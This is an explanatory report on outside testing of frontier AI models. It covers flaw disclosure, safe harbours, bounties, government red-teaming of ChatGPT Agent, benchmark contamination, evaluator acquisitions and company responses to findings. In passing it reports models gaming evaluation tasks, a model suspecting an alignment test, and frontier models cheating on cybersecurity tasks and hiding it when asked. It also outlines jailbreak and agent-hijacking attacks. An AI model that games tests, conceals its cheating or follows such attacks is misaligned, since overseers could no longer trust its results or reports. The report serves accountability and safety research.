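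When a developer commissions a test, the evaluator sends a report to the developer's staff, who can use it when deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI regularly includes summaries of such reports in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. The cards also cover less formal work. For example, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a version that refused nothing and scored how much its guidance would help an expert and a novice.

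The developer gains evidence and some credibility, while the evaluator gains access, an audience and often money. However, the evaluator may not be able to sell the same work again. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI published, the evaluator keeps the right to use its work only for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication. The public gets the summary and sometimes a longer report from the evaluator, once OpenAI has approved it.

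A short summary, such as one in a system card, can easily omit what a reader needs to interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw results gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gamed some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose if high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, which is the best reason to doubt the result.

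OpenAI wants evaluators to report how they set up a test, how much computing power they used and how they checked for such problems. It also asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This second request is sensible because a poor set-up can make a capable model look weak, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over outside evaluators' methods.

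Readers of evaluation reports have often learned little about the terms on which the evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Each report received 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it covered each topic, regardless of how good the testing was. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. Only three reports gave even minimal information about selection and pay, and all three came from developers. The reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and some evaluators have since become more open about their terms.

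### Reporting a flaw

Anybody who uses a model can find a flaw in it. In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025), MIT researcher Shayne Longpre said that people who find one usually email a single company, post the flaw on social media before somebody else can claim it, or tell nobody because they do not know whom to tell. People who find ordinary software flaws have better options, including established reporting platforms, legal protection and rewards. Google alone paid out about $12 million in rewards in a year.

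Longpre was presenting a proposal by a group of experts from universities, industry, security and civil society. They want AI to have a similar system of flaw disclosure, with four main parts:

- a standard form that gives the developer what it needs to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency
- a way to pass the report to everyone whose systems may share the flaw
- legal protection for the person who found it
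- payment for useful reports

The group does not want this to replace in-house testing. It argues that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and no company's staff is fluent in all of them. A doctor or lawyer may also notice a mistake that a software engineer would miss.

Passing reports on matters most for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a universal one works on a wide range of requests. Some work on several companies' models. If a finder tells only one of five affected companies, and that company doesn't share the report, the other four stay exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of 12 reporting systems, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors or publish them. The finder therefore has to fill in several forms, which range from 7 to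 53 fields and classify harms differently. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

FLARE-AI is the group's attempt at a solution. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter elsewhere, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. For other flaws, it asks only relevant questions, requires just six answers, and can send the report to dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases at once. It keeps no central copy unless the reporter chooses to send one to a database, which reduces the risk that attackers will steal a list of unfixed flaws.

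Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and say several organisations have agreed to receive reports, but they have not yet shown that the reporting system gets flaws fixed faster. Easier reporting creates more work for the people who read the reports. Anthropic already requires a working demonstration of each software vulnerability, and reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports written by AI.

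Outsiders with no contract sometimes get large companies to fix flaws. The security firm Radware found that ChatGPT's Deep Research agent could have let hackers steal data from Gmail accounts, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*. OpenAI patched the flaw, and the finding became public in September 2025. Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. In July 2026, The Hacker News reported that Zenity Labs had found a way for a single phishing link to set up a rogue AI agent inside a company that used ChatGPT. OpenAI has since dealt with that flaw too. Radware and Zenity Labs are security businesses that gain publicity from such discoveries. An ordinary user who notices that a model gives bad medical advice in Swahili has less to gain and may not know where to report it.

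### The case for a safe harbour

Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to make it do things that the company's terms of service forbid. A researcher who does this may lose an account that other work depends on, or face a lawsuit under American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour. According to a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wanted two promises: a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits by the company, and a technical one to protect their accounts.

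In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure rules. The strongest argument for this exchange is that the present rules mainly deter honest people, since terms of service will not stop a criminal.

One objection is that an attacker could claim to be doing research, and companies cannot always distinguish attackers from researchers by looking at a stream of alarming requests. The letter's supporters reply that protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that impartial reviewers could approve researchers in advance or hear appeals against bans. This seems workable for a professor with a written plan, but harder for an anonymous teenager who found something by accident.

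Governments and companies have only partly protected outside researchers who test AI systems. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But a lawyer at HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

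In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne advises companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. Adopting the safe harbour does not oblige a company to pay for new kinds of flaws.

### What developers accept now

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, only 8 per cent had no channel. Companies whose policies mentioned AI flaws were much keener to hear about some kinds than others.

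| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hijacking a model with planted instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer reports of flaws that look like ordinary security problems, partly because a stolen model costs the developer money, while false statements mostly harm whoever believes them. Companies also have practical reasons. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. The first point is a poor reason to ignore a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, because the weapon would harm people other than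 the user.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety flaws in March. It covers, for instance, attacks in which an outsider plants text that takes over a user's AI agent. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs occasional private programmes for particular dangers such as biological weapons. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it could exclude a serious flaw. An attack that works one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893).

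Anthropic's main bounty programme also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and directs people who find them to an email address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a separate scheme, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need permission to discuss the jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them. There is a good case for secrecy while a dangerous flaw remains open, but permanent secrecy is harder to defend because other developers could learn from the fix.

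The legal protection is also incomplete. In its May 2026 policy for the main programme, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, but it decides who did so "in our sole determination". The safe-harbour campaign had objected to this kind of wording two years earlier. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, and will never stop them reporting similar flaws to other companies. But it makes no promise about their accounts, and they must wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw in its own systems. The policy's entry for HackerOne's AI safe harbour is blank, which gives no sign that Anthropic has adopted it.

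### Two government testers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several findings from discovery to fix. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and use a computer for a person. OpenAI had given CAISI's staff early access, which helped them learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version.

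CAISI found two conventional security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Further analysis showed that combining the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself got past those protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, this could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

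A tester with only a few days might have stopped after the first analysis and reported two harmless bugs. CAISI needed time, early knowledge of the system, and people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI. OpenAI needed absorptive capacity, in this case staff who could understand an unfamiliar combination of attacks and knew which part to change.

The UK's AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI for longer, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the release of GPT-5 in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those protections and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep working. The two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened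 it, and the institute attacked it again.

The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. By the end, according to OpenAI, the institute thought the protections were substantially stronger. An attacker could still find a universal jailbreak, but would need sophisticated techniques and would set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably ban the account.

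OpenAI chose which successes to describe and did not say how many flaws remained open. The changes most directly helped its own users, and it did not mention whether anyone had warned other companies that sell similar agents. Still, the account is specific about what the testers found and what changed, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a flaw that let attackers impersonate its customers.

### From a Stanford paper to Meta's models

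A published method can reach every company at once, without anybody's permission. One example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* in May 2023.

Developers often train chat models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The usual method was to train a second model to predict these preferences, then use reinforcement learning to make the chat model produce answers that the second model scored highly. The Stanford group showed mathematically that a developer could skip the second model and train the chat model on the pairs directly. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

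L = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

*w* is the answer people preferred and *l* is the one they rejected. π is the probability the model currently assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before the training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so L is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, L falls to about 0.626.

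The group tested the method on models with up to about 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In October 2023, Hugging Face used it on a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral to make a chat model called Zephyr. Mistral used it on a larger model of its own in December. In July 2024, 14 months after the university paper came out, Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it had used DPO in training models with up to 405 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter model was one of the largest then available for download.

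Meta found that DPO needed less computing for large models than a standard reinforcement-learning method and performed better, especially at following instructions, but it had to modify the formula. Its engineers found that the markers showing where an answer starts and stops could destabilise training, making the model repeat itself or stop abruptly, so they left those markers out of the calculation. They also added a term to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling. A company without experts in this kind of training might have given up on DPO when the model began repeating itself.

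Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from Stanford researchers, gave Meta a cheaper way to train its models. The researchers gained recognition but had no control over how anyone used the method, which teaches a model whatever preferences a company supplies, good or bad. Outsiders can trace DPO from Stanford to Meta because Meta published the details, but a company that keeps its training secret can use a university's method without anybody knowing.

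### When companies train towards a test

A published benchmark travels just as freely, but its value as a test depends on companies not using it to train their models. Suppose a model can really solve a share *a* of a benchmark's questions, and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Its expected score is:

score = a + m(1 − a)

A model that can solve 60 per cent of the questions and has memorised a quarter of the answers will score 70 per cent. It will beat a better model that can solve 68 per cent and has memorised nothing. If both models have memorised half the answers, they will score 80 and 84 per cent. The better model then ranks first, but its lead is 4 points instead of 8.

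Researchers at the data company Scale AI tested for this effect by writing more than 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school mathematics (Zhang and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop further, which suggests partial memorisation. But the leading models of the time showed little sign of it, and all the models could solve many problems they had never seen.

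Companies can also train towards a test without seeing its answers, as Singh and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data showed. This can be useful, since a model trained to pass a good test of medical advice may give better medical advice. But the score then stops being good evidence about anything the test leaves out.

OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute had found both to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. That was a good use of them, but success against known jailbreaks is weak evidence that the system will stop new ones. The institute's repeated attacks were a better test because its staff could keep inventing new jailbreaks.

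Evaluators can keep their questions private or write new ones for each model, and OpenAI recommends doing both where possible. Private questions stay useful for longer, but other researchers cannot check them for mistakes or run the test themselves. Developers also replace their own tests. In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from an older set of safety questions and use a harder set of longer conversations instead.

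### Hiring the researchers

A company that hires researchers also gets knowledge that never made it into their papers, such as which ideas failed and which results they do not quite trust. Eric Mitchell, one of three lead authors on the DPO paper, later joined OpenAI. A new employee can also help a company understand other outsiders' work, although Cohen and Levinthal warned that hiring experts is not enough if they lack close links to the rest of the firm.

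When a large company hires an outside researcher, the company benefits, and usually the researcher does too. The outside group loses a member, and the public may lose a source of independent findings, because the researcher now needs the company's permission to publish. If the researcher worked on tests, the company has also hired one of the people best able to criticise it.

Large companies sometimes hire a whole team. In April 2025, OpenAI hired the people behind Context.ai, a start-up that made tools for evaluating AI models, and Context.ai wound down its products. That August, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop, which sold a platform for testing AI applications. Anthropic did not buy Humanloop's technology, and the platform closed in September. Customers who had used these tools to test models from several companies had to find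 other tools.

### Buying or licensing the laboratory

A large company sometimes buys a small one to close its projects. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) call these purchases "killer acquisitions" in their paper of that name about the drug industry. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a drug, but only $350 million if a small rival launches a competing one. The rival would earn $100 million from its drug but needs to spend another $60 million to finish it, so the project is worth $40 million to the rival. If the large company owned both drugs, it would earn $540 million. Finishing the second drug would therefore bring in only $40 million more and cost $60 million, so the company would drop it. The company would still gain by buying the project for up to $150 million, the amount it would lose if the rival launched its drug.

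The evidence fits this theory. Companies were less likely to keep developing an acquired drug if it overlapped with one of their own, especially when they faced little competition. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These were unusually common just below the deal size that triggers review by American authorities.

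Evaluation firms do not sell rival models, so a developer has less to gain by closing one than by closing a competitor. No purchase so far shows an evident motive to prevent embarrassing findings, though a developer could conceivably buy a tester for that reason. Context.ai's and Humanloop's products were discontinued, but the developers seem to have wanted the staff.

The clearest example of a company buying an evaluation firm is OpenAI's deal for Promptfoo, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March. Promptfoo began two years earlier as a free, open-source tool for testing how models respond to prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). The firm later sold a platform that businesses used to check their AI applications for data leaks, jailbreaks and other weaknesses. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier,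 its service for companies that run AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the price.

OpenAI planned to use Promptfoo's technology, so the purchase does not look like a killer acquisition. OpenAI also promised to maintain the open-source tools, which have about 130,000 active users a month, according to Futurum's *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*. But those users test models from many developers, including OpenAI, which will now own the tools. They can inspect the open-source code and keep developing it if OpenAI neglects it. However, OpenAI will decide which new tests its own staff build, and it may not prioritize a test that makes its models look worse than a competitor's.

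Other developers have also been buying companies. Meta bought Virtue AI, which attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. Meta was not the only company interested, according to a Chinese-language account by 郑 (2026), *为什么是 Virtue AI？*. Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems use it, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*. Opaque is not an evaluator, but outsiders could use similar technology to test a model without either side revealing its secrets, as AVERI did at Google. OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

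Some buyers of testing companies do not build frontier models. Beacon bought Haize Labs and will use its testing methods at 45 software companies (Dina, 2026, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*). In November, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, which monitor and test AI systems (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). These buyers have less reason to protect a particular developer's model, though the testers still lose control over what they work on.

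A small laboratory that wants to stay separate can sell licences, as Epoch AI does with the answer-checking programs for its unsolved mathematics problems. But this makes the laboratory less dependent on a single company only if several companies buy licences, and by July 2026 Epoch had licensed those programs only to OpenAI.

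## Do companies act on what outside testers find?

OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and it strengthened its biological safeguards after repeated attacks by the AI Security Institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites other safety issues that the same two institutes found before a release and developers then addressed. These cases show that companies can act on outside findings. But the public often hears of them because a company chose to describe them, so they are a poor guide to how often companies act. Measuring that would require starting from the testers' findings and checking what each company did next.

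Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for company responses to outside testers' serious findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They found a documented response to only about one in seven. This figure covers only what companies have reported publicly, and they may have done more.

### Counting findings and responses

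The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports. Many findings need no response from the developer, such as a finding that a model cannot do something dangerous.

They then narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. Each was based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. Using the developers' standards was a good choice, because a company can't as easily dismiss a finding as somebody else's idea of danger. But these frameworks are mainly about catastrophic risks, so the count is probably weak evidence of how companies respond to findings about, say, discrimination or bad medical advice.

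Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, the researchers looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. To meet this standard, a company had to have publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86.0 per cent).

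OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws appears to meet this definition. The company named CAISI, explained what an attacker could have done, and said how quickly it had fixed the problem.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had less success with its recommendations on the responsible deployment of generative AI. Six months after making them, it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. None had made the recommended changes, according to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*. These were recommendations about company policy rather than results of a model test, and a company may have good reasons to reject them. But the think tank did check whether the companies had acted, and most published evaluations include no promise to do so.

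Governments did not do much with the findings either. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action.

### Fixes that nobody announced

A strict definition makes the count easier to check, but it also groups very different kinds of behaviour together. In any of the 154 cases, the company may have ignored the finding, fixed the fault without telling anyone, announced a fix without crediting the tester, or done something the researchers thought too vague or too small to count.

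Let *s* be the share of the 154 findings that companies actually fixed without giving a public, attributed account. The true response rate is then:

response rate = (25 + 154*s*) / 179

| Silent fixes among the 154 | Share of the 154 | True response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 15 | 10% | 22% |
| 40 | 26% | 36% |
| 77 | 50% | 57% |
| 115 | 75% | 78% |

If companies quietly fixed half of the remaining 154 serious findings, they acted on 57 per cent of the total, not 14 per cent. Just 65 quiet fixes would be enough for a majority. Unreported fixes could therefore change the figure far more than sampling error, which would be only about 5 points either way if the 179 findings were a random sample.

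The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The study did not show that companies ignore 86 per cent of safety findings.

Research on Chinese developers has the same problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 models it reviewed from nine leading companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), but the companies could have tested those models privately.

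Companies probably fix many small faults without announcing it but rarely keep quiet about a large and expensive improvement, though this is a guess. Announcing a fix means admitting to a flaw, which may attract lawsuits or show attackers where to look. Staff may also not know which finding to credit, since a new round of training can change many behaviours at once. But a quick fix is good publicity, and OpenAI readily described several in detail.

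The published findings may also be unrepresentative. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets. Exit clauses in evaluators' contracts could also keep some findings from the public. If companies mostly suppress findings that they don't intend to act on, they act on a smaller share of findings than the published record suggests. But testers may also leave out problems that a company fixed before release, which would make the true share larger, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

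Some companies may have needed more time. A finding published in August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out.

### Telling silence from inaction

The easiest way to check whether a company has fixed a fault is to run the original test again on its current model. If the fault no longer appears, the company may have fixed it or may only have blocked the exact prompts in the published report. Testers can find out which by trying new versions of those prompts.

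A reported fault may also disappear for reasons unrelated to the report. To find out, testers would need to compare reported faults with similar unreported ones. If 60 per cent of reported faults disappeared within six months, but so did 45 per cent of the unreported ones, reporting would account for only about 15 of the 60 percentage points. This comparison would work only for minor faults, because leaving a dangerous one unreported for the sake of an experiment would be irresponsible.

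Company records could show in many cases whether an outsider's report led to a change. A dated engineering request that cites the report is good evidence that it did, and an embedded evaluator might be able to see such a request. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body overseeing evaluators should receive their full reports, including confidential material, so that it can hold the company accountable for corrective action. That outside body could then know about a fix that the company had good reason not to publicise.

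Companies could also publish a response without revealing how a fix works. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it could list which recommendations the company has adopted, who is responsible for each and when it expects to finish, with later updates on progress. A company that disagreed with a finding could say so. This would be enough to reclassify many of the 154 ambiguous findings.

### Why a company might not respond

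Sometimes the company thinks the finding is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large developers, argues that a lack of technical standards makes outside assessments inconsistent and hard to compare. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, prompting them as a user would. A developer could fairly object that such a test is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours with a set of tools.

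People who worry a great deal about AI admit that the measurements are poor. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. These problems are an equally good reason to doubt some alarming findings from outsiders and reassuring ones from the companies.

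At Google DeepMind, internal experts review outside testers' findings and rate the severity of the harm, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Those experts know the product well and can probably spot a misunderstanding quickly. But this lets the company decide how serious a complaint about its own model is, and a low rating gives it a reason not to act.

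Other findings arrive too late. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a paper that takes eight months to write and publish may describe a model that is four releases old. A company could reasonably decide not to repair a model that hardly anyone still uses, but it would have less reason to assume that the successor is free of the fault, because it may have trained both models in much the same way.

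Some faults are not confined to one model. When the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Replacing one of these models with another would not have prevented the cheating.

A tendency to cheat is also likely to cost more to fix than a software vulnerability. The developer may have to find out what in the model's training rewarded cheating, change it, and check that the model has not become worse at something else. Customers might not notice the improvement.

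Commercial priorities affect which tests companies run. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) quotes a developer's employee as saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is one interviewee's account, and it concerns running tests rather than acting on outsiders' results. Still, a company that needs a business reason to look for a problem probably also needs one to fix it.

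Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. But those incidents had already happened, and several had harmed the companies themselves. An outside tester usually has only evidence that something might go wrong, and companies can more easily delay acting on that.

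Finally, a company might not respond because nobody requires it to. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe this work as an audit. METR has since won much better terms for publishing its conclusions, but even a tester who can publish freely cannot make a company respond.

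### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

In principle, a company could bind itself to act on outside findings through its safety framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. A good framework works as a series of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, the company must reach a stated level of protection. If it cannot, it must stop developing or deploying the model until it can. It would not matter much whether an employee or an outsider ran the test.

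The frameworks that companies have published are much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so developers could have closed much of the gap by adopting measures from one another's frameworks.

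A finding might not lead to action because most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. They also did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. For example, if an evaluator shows that a model gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, a company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise and continue development.

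The thresholds were vague too. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several measured risk relative to their competitors. Under such a rule, a company might not act on proof that its model is dangerous if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

Few companies described having anyone to follow up on neglected findings. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

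Companies can be just as vague about their own tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* objected that OpenAI had not explained how it reached this conclusion or what results would have changed its mind. If a company does not say in advance which results would matter, an outside tester is unlikely to produce one that the company must accept.

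These scores measure companies' written commitments, not how often they respond to findings, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues admit that their scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in a young field without the decades of practice other industries have had. Some discretion is sensible when nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, but discretion makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

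#### Later revisions

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions of their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. It also urged Anthropic to restore the earlier commitments to pause that it retreated from in version 3.0 of its policy.

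*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75 per cent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. A framework can become longer and more detailed while its individual commitments weaken, so the two assessments do not necessarily conflict.

Zhu also checked whether companies clearly explained what had changed in each revision. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company's account either omitted the change or left its substance or direction unclear. The figure falls to 30 per cent if even a vague mention counts as disclosure. Companies omitted or failed to explain clearly 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

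An AI model did the first round of coding for this study. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. The count also gives a small change in wording the same weight as the loss of a major promise. Even so, when these companies left a change to their frameworks unexplained, it was usually a change for the worse, which is a reason to be wary of assuming good news when companies say nothing. But editing a policy is different from repairing a model, and companies may be quieter about one than the other.

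### Oversight in other industries

The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. In practice, a tester could examine the system, the company would have to answer the findings and fix the faults, and somebody would check that the fix worked and check again later.

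OpenAI did much of this voluntarily with CAISI, but that flaw was cheap to fix and put OpenAI's own customers at risk. A formal process would matter more for a flaw that is expensive to fix and mainly endangers people other than the company's customers.

The comparison is only suggestive. The researchers did not test whether adding these mechanisms would raise the response rate, and the bodies they propose as models for AI generally have legal authority. A non-profit such as METR could copy a food inspector's forms and deadlines, but it would still lack the inspector's power to penalise anyone and the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a factory's utilities.

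Finance also shows that long-established evaluators can fail. Credit rating agencies were part of the system well before 2008, yet they gave high ratings to bundles of loans that later collapsed.

A requirement to respond would probably be the easiest of the five mechanisms to copy, because it would not depend on everyone agreeing with the finding. A company could reply that the test was faulty, that it had already replaced the model or that the fix would cost too much. Testers could then challenge that reason, which they cannot do when the company says nothing.

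## Who should pay for testing and choose the tester?

If companies had to respond to every serious finding, they would have more reason to hire testers who find little. It would then matter even more who chooses and pays the testers, and at present that is mostly the developers.

### Who pays now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others ran the remaining 166 or so, an average of roughly two per card.

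The same outside evaluators appeared in different developers' model cards, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to test. Funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than would be expected by chance. That comparison shows little, because funders don't choose recipients at random. But the concentration means that several evaluators could lose money at once if a few funders withdrew their support.

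The study could count only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some financial ties. It also relied on developers' own documents, which leave out many tests that outsiders run after a release.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations. Donations pay for nearly all its work. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as people from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew and Packard foundations, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office.

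METR has become stricter about donors. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made or directed by a frontier company's employee. This rule is expensive for METR because it competes with those companies for staff, and the earlier post described fundraising as one of the limits on its hiring.

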